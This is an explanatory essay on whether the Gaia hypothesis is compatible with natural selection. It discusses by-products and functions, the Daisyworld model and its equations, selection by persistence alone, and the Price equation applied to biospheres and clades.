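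The argument does not rule out all cooperation. If a species lives in many separate groups, those with few cheats may grow faster and found more new groups, which can outweigh the advantage that cheats have within each group. Meynell and Lopez point out that group selection was disreputable when Doolittle and Dawkins wrote, but has since become part of an accepted theory of selection at several levels. They conclude that the worry about cheats is really about whether a population of groups exists. The worry is therefore most serious for benefits such as a cooler planet, which reach every organism on Earth and give no group an advantage over another, while benefits that stay within a patch of soil are easier to explain.

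The argument about cheats also applies only to organisms that bear an extra cost for the sake of the common environment. A plant releases oxygen because photosynthesis splits water, and a mutant that somehow held the oxygen back would gain nothing.

### Functions and by-products

The word "because" in premise 1 depends on a distinction between functions and by-products. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, illustrate it with the courtship dance of the bird of paradise. The dance attracts mates, and on the usual account selection produced or maintained it because it does so, which makes attracting mates its function. The dance also attracts predators, perhaps just as regularly, but this is a by-product because the dance evolved in spite of it.

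A trait's by-product can affect the organism that has the trait, as when a bird's dance attracts a predator. It can also appear at a different level. An earthworm's burrowing lets air into the soil, which increases the mass of microbes and leads to a greater diversity of plants. The worm burrows because this helps it survive and reproduce, but the diversity is a property of the whole community.

Critics of Gaia regard its regulating processes as by-products. Lovelock and Margulis thought methane production used too much energy to be mere waste, but the microbes that make methane get their own energy from the reaction. Methane production therefore needs no planetary explanation, and its effects on the upper atmosphere could be by-products.

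An effect can be important even if it is a by-product. The geoscientist Tyler Volk accepts that organisms do not build the environment for their own benefit, and describes Gaia as the result of their metabolic by-products. Hermida and Okasha think this amounts to giving up the Gaia hypothesis, because hardly anyone disputes that life helps keep the Earth habitable. In their view, the dispute is over whether life regulates its surroundings for its own benefit or has merely been lucky.

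### How a by-product can be selected

A by-product of selection at one level can acquire a function at a higher one. Hermida and Okasha describe a group of related species. In some of them, young animals move far from their birthplace before they breed. Selection among individuals may favour this because it reduces inbreeding. As a by-product, these species come to occupy wider areas. If a wide range protects a species from extinction, wide-ranging species will become more common over a long time, and it is then no longer obvious whether a wide range is a by-product or has a function.

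One must first check that selection is acting on whole species. Hermida and Okasha imagine that grey squirrels forage better than red ones and eventually drive them to extinction. This outcome is not due to chance, but it is only the sum of many contests between individual squirrels, which the greys tended to win. Biologists call this species sorting, as opposed to species selection.

The fate of a species always depends on its members, so selection among species cannot be defined as requiring that it does not. Hermida and Okasha instead use a test that John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler proposed. In both examples, some trait of the species is correlated with its survival, and the test is whether selection among individuals explains that correlation. It does for the squirrels, since being a species of grey squirrels is correlated with survival only because individual greys outcompete individual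 reds.

If local droughts kill off one of five wide-ranging species and four of five narrow-ranging ones, the share of wide-ranging species rises from a half to four fifths. Selection among individuals explains why some species had wide ranges, but the droughts explain why a wide range helped a species survive. A wide range therefore has a function for the species, even though it began as a by-product of selection among individuals.

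Sexual reproduction may be a real case of selection among species. It has disadvantages for individuals, but one hypothesis is that it has lasted in animals because asexual species lack the genetic variation to cope with sudden changes in their environment, and die out.

This weakens one version of the objection to Gaia. Selection can act on mutations even though they arise by accident, so it is not enough for critics to show that nutrient recycling or climate regulation began as a side effect of what organisms do for themselves. They must also argue that no selection took place at the higher level, which requires premises 3 and 4.

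### Cahen on the goals of ecosystems

In 1988 Harley Cahen used the distinction between goals and by-products to answer whether we owe ecosystems moral consideration. Some philosophers hold that we owe it to plants, which feel nothing but persistently pursue biological goals such as growth. Their argument could extend to ecosystems if ecosystems also pursue goals, as a forest seems to when it grows back after a fire.

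Cahen replied that a system can have interests because of its goals, but not because of the incidental effects of what its parts do. Each tree in the burnt forest grows because growing helped its ancestors reproduce, and the forest's return may be only the combined result. Cahen thought the forest itself could have the goal of recovering only if selection acted on whole communities. Mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory explained communities by selection on individuals. If they were right, the apparent goals of ecosystems were by-products and gave nobody a duty to protect ecosystems for their own sake.

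Cahen's conclusion is conditional, so evidence of selection among communities would overturn it. It also relies on an origin-based account of goals, so it would not persuade someone who holds an organizational account.

### Which premise each reply denies

Lovelock later gave up premise 1. If the whole system regulates itself, but not because this is good for life, the critics' argument does not apply. For the same reason, it does not apply to Volk's version of Gaia.

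Other defenders deny that beneficial regulation needs selection at the level of the whole (roughly premise 2). Timothy Lenton and colleagues accept in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018) that selection among interacting biospheres is implausible, but point out that stability is a general property of dynamical systems and that feedback may explain it. Arthur and Wilkinson argue in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026) that Gaia has to be consistent with natural selection but need not be explained by it, just as meteorologists do not use the equations of quantum mechanics to forecast the weather. Meynell and Lopez argue that the Earth could be an organism without being the kind of individual that selection acts on.

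These replies work if "beneficial" means only that the regulation happens to suit life. If it means that the regulation exists because it suits life, feedback alone is not enough to make that true, and the defenders have in effect dropped premise 1 instead. Boyle also objects that a Gaia without selection is hardly specific to life. Lifeless systems also hold steady through negative feedback, as the natural nuclear reactor at Oklo in Gabon once did.

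By 2019 Doolittle had come to think that he and Dawkins were wrong about the need for reproduction (premise 3) and the lack of a population (premise 4). He now argues that selection can work through differences in persistence, and that life on Earth began as one of several competing lineages. A related proposal is that selection acts on nutrient cycles, of which there are many. Advocates of sequential selection go further and apply selection to the successive states of a single system. Hermida and Okasha grant that selection does not require reproduction but think it does require a population, so they judge the traditional critique "basically correct".

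Lenton's *Gaia and Natural Selection* (1998) answers the argument from cheats by making natural selection an integral part of Gaia. Bio4Climate's *Gaia and natural selection* summarizes the view that organisms have traits that alter the environment because the benefit to the organism outweighs the energy it uses. Regulation therefore does not depend on altruism, and a mutant that stopped contributing would usually be worse off. Lovelock adds that regulation in Daisyworld continues even when some daisies contribute nothing.

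This is a good answer to the problem of cheats, but it does not show that traits that benefit their bearers will have helpful side effects. Boyle and colleagues (2025), who defend a form of selection by survival, concede that local natural selection will often favour traits that eventually destabilize the climate. For example, a dark leaf that warms its plant will also warm the planet, whether the planet is too cold or already too hot.

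## How feedback can regulate a planet without selecting it

Dawkins doubted that anyone could build a working model in which ordinary selection among organisms regulates a planet. Watson and Lovelock (1983) presented such a model, Daisyworld, in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and a sun that slowly brightens. Only black daisies and white daisies live there. The planet has no rivals or offspring, and nothing on it can plan ahead. Watson and Lovelock warned readers that they were modelling a fictional world, not the Earth, though one that clearly displays a property they thought the Earth has.

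### The equations

Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5 °C and cannot grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C. At a local temperature T, their growth rate is

β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

which gives 1 at 22.5 °C, 0.918 at 27.5 °C and 0 at either limit. Daisies spread only onto bare ground and die at a constant rate of 0.3. If one kind covers a share *a* of the planet, and a share *x* is bare, then

rate of change of *a* = *a* (*x*β − 0.3)

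A kind therefore spreads when *x*β is above 0.3 and shrinks when it is below. The two kinds compete only for bare ground.

Colour matters because of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75. The planet's albedo, A, is the average of these, weighted by area. Its temperature, Te, follows from the balance between the heat it radiates and the sunlight it absorbs, both in watts per square metre:

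σ (Te + 273)⁴ = 917 L (1 − A)

Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and L is the brightness of the sun relative to a reference value. The figure of 917 is much higher than the average sunlight falling on the Earth. Wood, Ackland and colleagues explain in *Daisyworld* (2008) that it makes up for the Earth's lower albedo and its greenhouse effect.

The last equation gives the temperature of each patch:

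T = Te + 20 (A − albedo of the patch)

Black patches are warmer than the planet's average and white patches are cooler. The factor of 20 reflects how poorly heat spreads between them. If heat spread perfectly, the factor would be 0 and every patch would have the same temperature.

### Why the temperature holds

When both kinds of daisy cover a steady area, *x*β must equal 0.3 for each. They share the bare ground, so their growth rates must be equal. The growth curve is symmetrical, so two patches at different temperatures can have the same growth rate only if one is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. The last equation fixes the gap between them at 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 °C, so the black patches must be at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C.

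As long as both kinds of daisy survive, their patches return to these two temperatures, because nothing in this argument depends on the sun's brightness. The growth rate is then always 0.918, the bare share of the ground is 0.3/0.918, or 0.327, and daisies cover the other 67 per cent.

The mix of colours changes. Suppose the sun brightens and every patch warms by 2 °C. The black patches, now at 29.5 °C, are further from the optimum, and their growth rate drops to 0.840. The white patches, now at 19.5 °C, are closer to it, and their growth rate rises to 0.971. The black area starts to shrink by about 2.6 per cent per unit of time, and the white area starts to grow by 1.7 per cent. The planet becomes paler and cools until the black patches are back at 27.5 °C and the white patches at 17.5 °C.

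Oddly, the planet as a whole ends up slightly cooler than before. Bare ground stays at 22.5 °C while both kinds of daisy are present, so the planet's temperature is an average of three fixed temperatures. Each white patch that replaces a black one brings this average down. Solving the equations for three levels of brightness gives:

| Brightness (L) | Lifeless planet | Planet with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
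|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

Over this range the lifeless planet warms by 30 °C, while Daisyworld cools by 4.5 °C.

### Where regulation collapses

According to Wood and colleagues, black and white daisies coexist from L = 0.75 to L = 1.38. Above that, only white daisies remain. They have no black daisies left to replace, so the planet begins to warm with the sun. At first this helps the white daisies, whose patches are still cooler than the optimum of 22.5 °C. They pass the optimum at about L = 1.48, after which warming slows their growth. Any loss of white ground then darkens the planet, which warms it and slows their growth further.

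With Watson and Lovelock's constants, the extra bare ground makes up for this until L reaches about 1.56. The white daisies, which still cover more than 60 per cent of the planet, then die out, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C.

Dimming the sun a little would not bring them back, because the bare planet is far hotter than the living one was at the same brightness. A few surviving white seeds could not spread until L had fallen to about 1.22. This dependence on the system's past is called hysteresis.

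### Rein control

Engineers and physiologists would recognize Daisyworld as a case of rein control. A rein can pull but not push, so a rider needs one on each side to steer a horse both ways. A heater alone can keep a room at 22.5 °C only if it is always colder outside; if it can also be hotter, the room needs a cooler too. Daisyworld has black daisies that raise its temperature and white daisies that lower it. The body likewise controls blood sugar with two opposed hormones, insulin and glucagon. Boyle notes that the mathematician Peter Saunders took his account of this from work on Gaia.

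Feedback from one type of daisy can also regulate temperature. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) considers a planet without white daisies. Black daisies warm it past their own optimum until the heat limits their growth, and the temperature settles between the optimum and the upper limit. With the original constants, a planet with only black daisies warms from about 29.5 °C to 32.3 °C as luminosity (L) rises from 0.8 to 1, while a lifeless one warms by 16 °C. The regulation is good, but the planet is uncomfortably hot for daisies, and their cover falls from 59 to 15 per cent. Regulation can therefore keep a planet habitable without keeping it close to the best conditions for life.

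Watson and Lovelock also reversed one of the feedbacks by supposing that warm air rising over black daisies forms white clouds, so that black daisies, like white ones, cool the planet. Black daisies are still locally warmer, which is an advantage on a cool planet, and they drive the white ones extinct. The temperature nevertheless stays fairly steady, on the cold side of the optimum. Watson and Lovelock concluded that regulation requires a growth curve with a peak. Whether life warms or cools the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a point where more life means slower growth.

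In the model, black and white daisies together regulate temperature only if their patches have different temperatures. Wood and colleagues point out that if heat spread instantly, neither colour would have an advantage and their coexistence would no longer regulate anything. This matters for applying the model to the Earth because carbon dioxide and oxygen mix through the whole atmosphere, so an organism that releases or absorbs them changes conditions for its competitors as much as for itself.

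A single rein can still work in that case. Watson and Lovelock gave the example of carbon dioxide. If life on the whole removes the gas from the air, a cold spell that slows life down will let the gas build up and warm the planet. Lenton (2025) says in *The evolution of Gaia(s)* that models of this kind can explain the long-term regulation of well-mixed gases without natural selection, because the feedback acts on the growth of the whole community. Natural selection could play a part where the effects are more local, as when marine algae release a sulphur gas that helps clouds form above them.

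### Is the regulation "baked in"?

Doolittle was not persuaded, and wrote in a 2024 book quoted by Arthur and Wilkinson that the regulation in Daisyworld is "baked in". Boyle makes the same objection in more detail. Natural selection produced the two hormones that control the body's blood sugar, whereas Daisyworld's two reins "must be built into the underlying assumptions of the model". In the model, the kind of daisy that grows faster when the planet is too hot just happens to be the kind that cools it.

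Wood and colleagues largely concede the point about the original Daisyworld model. A black daisy warms both itself and the planet, so on a cold planet, what helps the daisy also helps everything else. They call this a special case that is uncommon in the real world.

Arthur and Wilkinson answer that Watson and Lovelock set out only to show that regulation could emerge from interactions between life and its environment, which people doubted at the time. They also cite many later models in which organisms evolve, including the Flask model of microbes that recycle nutrients, and they think Doolittle has overlooked this work. Doolittle does acknowledge that Lenton and others have built mathematical models of Gaia, and he describes his own work as "purely verbal".

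"Baked in" could refer to several assumptions, and the later models do not remove all of them. One is that the modellers supplied exactly the two colours needed. Wood and colleagues describe a model by von Bloh and others in which daisies spread across a grid and their albedo can mutate to any value. This model regulates temperature almost perfectly, so the modellers do not need to choose the colours in advance.

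Another possible weakness is the absence of cheats. Lovelock added grey daisies that cheated by making no pigment, which let them grow faster, but regulation barely changed. The grey daisies did well when the temperature was ideal and declined when it was not, since a black daisy on a cold planet is warmer than its grey neighbour.

The link between an organism's own advantage and its effect on the planet is harder to remove. *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations* (Alcabes, Olson and Abbot, 2020) uses a model called ExoGaia that removes it. Each planet has a random network of chemical reactions among gases that either warm or cool it. Microbes consume one gas and excrete another, and their descendants can mutate to use different ones. All the microbes on a planet share one temperature, so none gains an advantage over its neighbours by correcting it.

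Alcabes and colleagues made 100 such planets, seeded each with life ten times, and then changed the heat arriving from outside. Regulation emerged on only some planets. When the heat suddenly rose by 10 per cent and then faded back, life survived in all ten seedings on 23 planets. A sudden change of about 30 per cent killed everything on every planet, but a gradual increase had to reach 140 per cent to do the same. As the heat rose, the microbes reduced the gases that trapped warmth, and regulation failed once none of these gases were left.

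Most of the planets did not regulate reliably, which counts against the claim that such models must regulate. But ExoGaia shares the original Daisyworld's important assumption that all organisms prefer the same temperature and that this preference never changes.

### When feedback destabilizes

In real organisms, preferences can evolve. Suppose the black daisies, having established themselves first, adapt to the 27.5 °C of their own patches. Their growth rate rises from 0.918 to 1, and they spread until only 30 per cent of the ground is bare. The white daisies, still growing at 0.918, now have an *x*β of 0.3 × 0.918 = 0.275. This is less than their death rate of 0.3, so they begin to decline.

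As the planet darkens and warms, the white patches warm too, and they shrink more slowly until they reach their optimum of 22.5 °C. If the sun then brightens further, they get hotter than that, and each loss of white ground heats the remaining white patches and speeds up the next loss. If the black daisies keep adapting, they take over the planet. At L = 1, its temperature would then be about 50 °C, compared with 27 °C if it were lifeless. The daisies would survive, but they would heat the planet instead of regulating its temperature.

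Robertson and Robinson found this sort of breakdown in 1998 when they let the daisies' preferred temperature evolve. In an earlier model by Keeling, a species as dark as the black daisies but which grew best at 33 °C displaced them, overheated the white daisies and eventually killed all life.

Lenton and Lovelock objected that unlimited adaptation is physically absurd because it would let life flourish near absolute zero. Regulation returned when they made organisms grow more slowly the further their preferred temperature was from a chemical ideal. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) also found that mutation and selection of albedo can extend the range of regulation, and that adaptation to prevailing conditions can extend the range over which life survives.

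Regulation therefore depends largely on whether organisms change their surroundings faster than they adapt to them. Wood and colleagues describe a model by Williams and Noble in which both albedo and preferred temperature mutate. Regulation failed when albedo mutated much more slowly than preference, and returned when albedo mutated fast enough. At still higher rates, the planet held one temperature for a long period, collapsed, and then settled at a warmer one.

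In another model with both kinds of mutation, the planet swung back and forth over hundreds of daisy generations. Dark, heat-preferring daisies spread and spoiled the climate, the population crashed, and daisies from patches that happened to be free of the dark ones recolonized the planet. Delays can also cause swings, because daisies that respond to past temperatures may still be correcting a disturbance after it has ended.

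Hermida and Okasha conclude that feedback between life and its environment can be disruptive as well as stabilizing. Daisyworld and its successors show that regulation is possible without selection among planets, but they do not show that it is likely on a given planet and cannot show that it happened on Earth.

### A steady state is not yet homeostasis

Hermida and Okasha add that stability by itself needs no Gaian explanation. Any planet that absorbs sunlight and gives off heat should reach a steady state. If an asteroid heated a lifeless Daisyworld at L = 1, for example, the planet would radiate more than it absorbed and cool back to 26.9 °C. Living things on a real planet take part in its flows of energy and chemicals, so they contribute to its steady state without necessarily regulating anything. Hermida and Okasha argue that a Gaian explanation might be needed for why conditions have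 stayed habitable for so long.

When the brightness is raised to 1.2, the lifeless planet reaches a new steady state at 40.9 °C, like the bath with its tap opened further. But the planet with daisies settles at 20.1 °C, because their response opposes the change.

The perturbation test can establish that the daisies are responsible for keeping the planet's surface temperature within the 5 to 40 °C range in which they can grow. Brightening or dimming the sun by 20 per cent leaves the temperature well inside this range. Watson and Lovelock also disabled the daisies' response by giving them all the same albedo as bare ground. These neutral daisies grow, compete and die exactly as before, but they have no effect on the planet's temperature. With the original constants, they can survive only at solar luminosities from about L = 0.77 to L = 1.14, whereas black and white daisies together keep the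 planet inhabited from about 0.72 to 1.56.

The test also shows that the daisies regulate the local temperatures of their patches, not the planet's average temperature, which drifts downwards as the sun brightens. The total area of daisies stays constant too, but the daisies do not regulate it. If the death rate falls from 0.3 to 0.2, they cover 78 per cent of the planet instead of 67, while the patches remain at 17.5 and 27.5 °C. Daisyworld holds these temperatures although it contains no thermostat set to either of them.

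The response exists because each daisy's colour affects its own growth, and the effect on the planet is a by-product. On an origin-based account, Daisyworld therefore regulates its temperature without having a goal. An organizational account could attribute a goal to it, because the daisies maintain the conditions that keep them alive.

Daisyworld passes the third step clearly because its modelers could change the color of every daisy. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* (Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a small version from genetically engineered microbes, which would let experimenters try the same kind of change in living organisms.

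## Natural selection by survival alone

Feedback can regulate a planet even if natural selection did not shape it. Whole ecosystems or biospheres might still be products of selection if selection could work without reproduction. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argued that it can for clonal plants and ecosystems, and in 2014 Doolittle made a similar argument about Gaia. They hold that it is enough for some things to last longer than others because of how they differ.

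### Fitness as persistence

Bouchard's best-known example is the quaking aspen. This tree can reproduce by seed, but it also sends out underground runners that come up as new trunks. What looks like a forest may therefore be one plant, whose trunks share nutrients through a single root system. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes Bouchard's description of groves that survive for thousands of years, the largest probably covering more than 100 acres.

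Biologists usually measure fitness by counting offspring. By that measure, a grove that held a valley for 5,000 years without producing a seedling would have zero fitness, even if it had kept out all its competitors. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, Bouchard (2008) proposed measuring fitness by how long a lineage persists. On this view, reproduction is only one way of persisting, and a lineage can consist of a single individual that stays alive, provided its parts last or die together. Bouchard later extended the idea to communities of several species, such as termites and the fungus they live with.

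### A population that only shrinks

Suppose there are 1,000 lineages that never reproduce. Half are sturdy, with a 10 per cent chance of extinction in each period, and half are fragile, with a 20 per cent chance. On average, the numbers change as follows:

| Periods | Sturdy | Fragile | Total | Sturdy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 174 | 54 | 228 | 76% |
| 20 | 61 | 6 | 67 | 91% |
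| 30 | 21 | 1 | 22 | 97% |

The ratio of sturdy to fragile lineages grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each period. The shares would change in the same way in a population of constant size whose sturdy members left 12.5 per cent more offspring. Doolittle can therefore describe natural selection as an increase in the frequency of the selected types, whether they become more numerous or the others become rarer. He would add differential persistence to Lewontin's recipe and count a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as inheritance.

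However, no lineage in this example becomes sturdier. In Doolittle's 2014 proposal, as Hermida and Okasha describe it, lineages also change, and some happen to acquire traits that help them survive. These traits can be by-products of ordinary selection among the organisms in the lineage.

Suppose that all 1,000 lineages start out fragile, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each period. Those that survive a period without a protective trait have a 5 per cent chance of acquiring one, which lowers their later risk to 10 per cent. After ten periods, about 81 protected and 64 unprotected lineages remain, so 56 per cent of the survivors have the trait. If the trait had no effect on survival, 40 per cent would have it. Selection by survival accounts for the difference of 16 percentage points.

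The survivors now have a trait that no lineage had at the start. If lineages could acquire several such traits, those that lasted longest would also have had the most time to acquire them.

### Granite, atoms and dice

Rocks undergo something similar to natural selection. The biologist Leigh Van Valen described the weathering of granite in 1989, in a passage reproduced in *Van Valen on Darwinian physics* (2016). Granite consists mainly of feldspar and quartz. Weathering turns the feldspar to clay but hardly affects the quartz. Streams carry the quartz away, and it eventually forms most beaches. The surviving grains are, on average, more resistant to weathering than those in the original rock.

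Van Valen offered the beach as a genuine case of natural selection, though counting it as one may seem a good reason to reject selection by survival. He thought that the lack of reproduction limits what such evolution can do, but that one should not confuse this limit with selection itself.

In 2006 Okasha pointed out that atoms differ in how likely they are to decay, and buildings in how likely they are to be demolished. He thought this weak kind of selection, by survival alone, was not very interesting because it would not lead to adaptations. Doolittle answers that atoms do not become more durable as they age, and buildings do so only if people work on them. But biological communities keep evolving, so those that last can become better at lasting.

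Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduce the weaker process to a game. Players roll a large number of ten-sided dice once, and each die stays on the table for as many turns as the number it shows. The dice on the table average 5.5 on the first turn. By the fifth turn, every die showing less than 5 has gone, and the average is 7.5. For dice with M faces, the average on turn t is (M + t)/2. The average rises although no die has changed, so Arthur and Nicholson call the apparent improvement a sampling artefact.

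Arthur and Wilkinson similarly think it is almost a tautology that survivors have properties that enable them to survive. They think the idea explains something substantial only if the surviving things also change. Lineages that acquire protective traits meet this condition, unlike quartz grains and dice.

The condition also matters for functions. On Wright's account, a feature has a function if it is there because of what it does. Grains on a beach are hard because hard grains resisted weathering, so their hardness seems to have the function of resisting it. Anyone who argues that selection by survival gives ecosystems functions must either accept this odd result or explain why the grains' hardness has no function.

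### Why a trait remains and how it arose

Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", in a line that Hermida and Okasha quote. His main reason is that it cannot explain everything that ordinary selection can. Papale uses Godfrey-Smith's distinction between distribution explanations, which are about why a trait is common in a population, and origin explanations, which are about how a new and perhaps complicated trait came to exist. Selection by survival can explain why 76 per cent of the lineages are sturdy, but not how any of them became sturdy.

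Ordinary selection doesn't produce mutations either, but it makes complicated combinations of them more likely. Suppose only lineages that have one protective trait can acquire a second, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so per period. A single protected lineage lasts about ten periods, so it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting the second trait before it dies out. If it could multiply into 1,000 copies, one of them would typically get the trait within a period or so. Papale argues that without such multiplication, a population that merely persists will probably disappear before its members accumulate many improvements.

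Hermida and Okasha accept that selection by survival cannot explain where a trait came from, but they think a trait maintained by such selection can still be an adaptation, such as the wide ranges that protect species from extinction. This is a good reply for simple traits, but selection by survival does not make complicated traits any more likely to arise.

In another reply, Bourrat (2023) argues in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* that selection by survival can produce complex structures if the survivors grow to replace what has been lost. In the first example, the 228 lineages left after ten periods could fill the space of the original 1,000 if each became about 4.4 times as large, much as aspen groves can spread over ground where others have died. If larger lineages have proportionately more chances to acquire useful traits, the total number of chances need not fall. This could work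 for groves or ecosystems that live side by side, but one planet's biosphere cannot grow into the space left by another's.

Papale and the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau go further and argue that even complex adaptations don't require parents and offspring. In Papale's version, a population needs "memory", meaning that its make-up carries over from one time to the next, and "regeneration", meaning that new members replace lost ones. Reproduction provides both, but other processes might too.

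Charbonneau imagines a researcher who synthesizes bacteria that cannot reproduce and exposes them to a poison. The researcher records each variety's share of the survivors, then makes a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant variety dominates, although none of the bacteria had a parent.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, object that the researcher is doing work that the population should do itself. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people underwater, and whom nobody would call a good swimmer.

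Papale's own, more natural example is the many animals that pick up their microbes from the environment rather than from their parents. The combination of an animal and its microbes can then reappear in each generation without descending from any particular earlier combination. Zhang and Li agree that these combinations have no parents, but deny that they are full units of selection. A mutation that kills the animal may do its microbes little lasting harm, because they can live freely or move to another host. Without a shared fate, the partners are unlikely to evolve complex adaptations together.

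Zhang and Li deny that selection through survival alone can build anything like an eye, though they do not dispute that such selection can occur. Bourrat has used computer models to argue that reproduction itself could evolve from simpler selection by survival but, according to Zhang and Li, concedes that complex adaptations need some form of reproduction.

These objections weaken Doolittle's proposal less than they weaken Papale's and Charbonneau's. Doolittle claims only that a long-lasting biosphere should have more stabilizing features than chance or selection among organisms would give it, not that Gaia is as intricately organized as an animal. A few separate traits that each made extinction less likely would be enough for his claim.

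### From a thousand lineages to one

Arthur considers selection by persistence well established despite Zhang and Li's criticism. He thinks the neglected problem is what it could mean to select from a set of one. Doolittle argues that a biosphere that has lasted a long time is more likely to have acquired protective traits, even if it never had any rivals.

This is correct as a statement about probability. In the second example, any one lineage has about a 15 per cent chance of lasting ten periods. If it does last, the chance that it has the protective trait is 56 per cent, regardless of the other 999 lineages. This is the same as the share of survivors with the trait in the original thousand.

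Hermida and Okasha reply that such a trait would still not be an adaptation of the biosphere, because nothing selected that biosphere over another. They use an example from Elliott Sober, in which all the children in a class are unusually good at music. Each child may have had intensive training, or the school may have admitted only children who passed a difficult music exam. Training would explain how each child became musical, whereas the exam would explain only why the class contains these children rather than others.

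Darwinian explanations are like the exam because they explain the make-up of a population. An account of how one biosphere acquired stabilizing features over time is like the training, so Hermida and Okasha do not regard it as Darwinian, though they accept that it could be scientifically valuable.

Selection by survival alone would be hard to test with only one biosphere to study. Even if that biosphere has a protective trait, it may have survived by chance. With a thousand lineages, researchers could check whether those with the trait survived more often than those without it.

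Arthur and Wilkinson think an explanation succeeds or fails regardless of whether biologists agree to call it Darwinian. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the Earth's stability, but the dispute is about more than a label for anyone who holds an origin-based account of goals.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from other causes of change in a population. Bourrat uses this version of it:

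ΔZ̄ = H² β Var(Z) + E(ΔZ)

Its terms are:

- **Z** is the value of some trait in each member of the population, and **ΔZ̄** is the change in its average between two times.
- **Var(Z)** is the variance of the trait, which measures how much the members differ.
- **β** is the slope of the line that relates the trait to relative growth, which is a member's growth or reproduction divided by the population's average. It shows how strongly the trait affects success.
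- **H²** is heritability, or how closely the trait in offspring follows the trait in their parents. For things that persist without reproducing, the comparison is between a thing and its later self.
- **E(ΔZ)** is the average change in the members themselves, or from parents to offspring. It is called transmission bias.

The selection term is the product H² β Var(Z), whose three factors match Lewontin's conditions of inheritance, differences in fitness and variation. If any factor is zero, selection contributes nothing. The equation can compare a population at any two times, so it doesn't require generations.

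To apply the equation to the original 1,000 lineages, let Z be 1 for a sturdy lineage and 0 for a fragile one, which gives a variance of 0.25. After ten periods, 34.9 per cent of the sturdy lineages and 10.7 per cent of the fragile ones survive, for an average of 22.8 per cent. Relative growth is therefore 1.53 for sturdy lineages and 0.47 for fragile ones, so β is 1.06. No lineage changes kind, so H² is 1 and the transmission bias is 0. The selection term is 1 × 1.06 × 0.25, or about 0.26, which matches the rise in the sturdy share from 50 to 76 per cent.

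As Bourrat points out, the equation is a mathematical identity with no empirical content, and how to interpret its terms is a separate question. The equation therefore does not prove that survival without reproduction is natural selection.

### What the equation implies for a single Gaia

A population of one Gaia has no variation, so Var(Z) is zero and the selection term disappears. (Strictly, β and H² are then undefined, because calculating them requires dividing by the variance.) The equation reduces to ΔZ̄ = ΔZ, meaning that the average changed because Gaia did. This is a mathematical version of the critics' fourth premise.

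But Gaia is made up of ecosystems. If its albedo is the average of theirs, the same equation can divide a change in Gaia's albedo into selection among ecosystems and change within them. Applying the equation again divides the change within ecosystems into selection among organisms and change from one generation of organisms to the next.

Bourrat imagines a planet that turns from black (albedo 0) to white (albedo 1) in four equal steps. It begins with four black ecosystems of equal size. The three levels of description give different accounts of each step:

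| Step | Gaia's albedo | Among ecosystems | Among organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | One ecosystem changes | Mutation |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Selection | Selection |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Ecosystems change | Mutation |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | Ecosystems change | Selection |

In the second step, two of the three black ecosystems disappear, and the remaining black one and the white one each grow to fill half the planet. The white share rises from a quarter to a half, entirely through selection among ecosystems. At the level of Gaia, the same event is a single system changing colour, without selection. Bourrat regards these descriptions as equally correct.

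So if Gaia has adaptations, they must come from selection among its parts, but such selection need not produce any. Bourrat notes that selection favouring white organisms in one ecosystem and black ones in another may leave the planet's albedo unchanged.

Another difficulty is that the equation shows which trait spread, not whether its spread was good for the whole. The selection term in the second step would be the same even if the white ecosystem went on to freeze the planet. Bourrat accepts that an adaptation of the parts need not be an adaptation of the whole, but thinks it is still legitimate to call Gaia adapted if selection at lower levels produced the change in it. This claim is weaker than the one the critics attacked, that Gaia has traits because they benefit Gaia.

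Bourrat also acknowledges that the equation cannot explain why such a system would last. He argues separately that patches harmed by their own by-products will collapse and less harmful neighbours will colonize the space. As with cheats, this works only where the effects stay local, and the harm must also appear quickly.

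## Clades, nutrient cycles and ecosystems as units that persist

There is only one biosphere, but it contains many smaller systems, some of which last longer or spread further than others. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues therefore suggest looking for properties of whole systems that affect how long they persist. Lenton has since loosened Lewontin's recipe so it could apply to clades, nutrient cycles or ecosystems. In this version, continuity replaces inheritance from parents, which means that each kind must keep its properties for long enough.

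### Clades

All known bacteria, plants, animals and fungi belong to a single clade, descended from a cell that biologists call LUCA, the last universal common ancestor. Lenton cites genetic evidence that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago. It was already a sophisticated cell, with most of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Doolittle infers that LUCA competed with other cells, whose descendants have all died out.

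LUCA's line could have outlasted the others by luck, but Doolittle thinks that some of its properties helped. Its members shared a genetic code, so they could use genes picked up from one another. They also shared a biochemistry, which made most of them edible to something else. As the clade grew, its species spread to many places and came to live in many ways. Doolittle regards features such as this diversity as adaptations of the clade, because they helped it survive and no single species has them.

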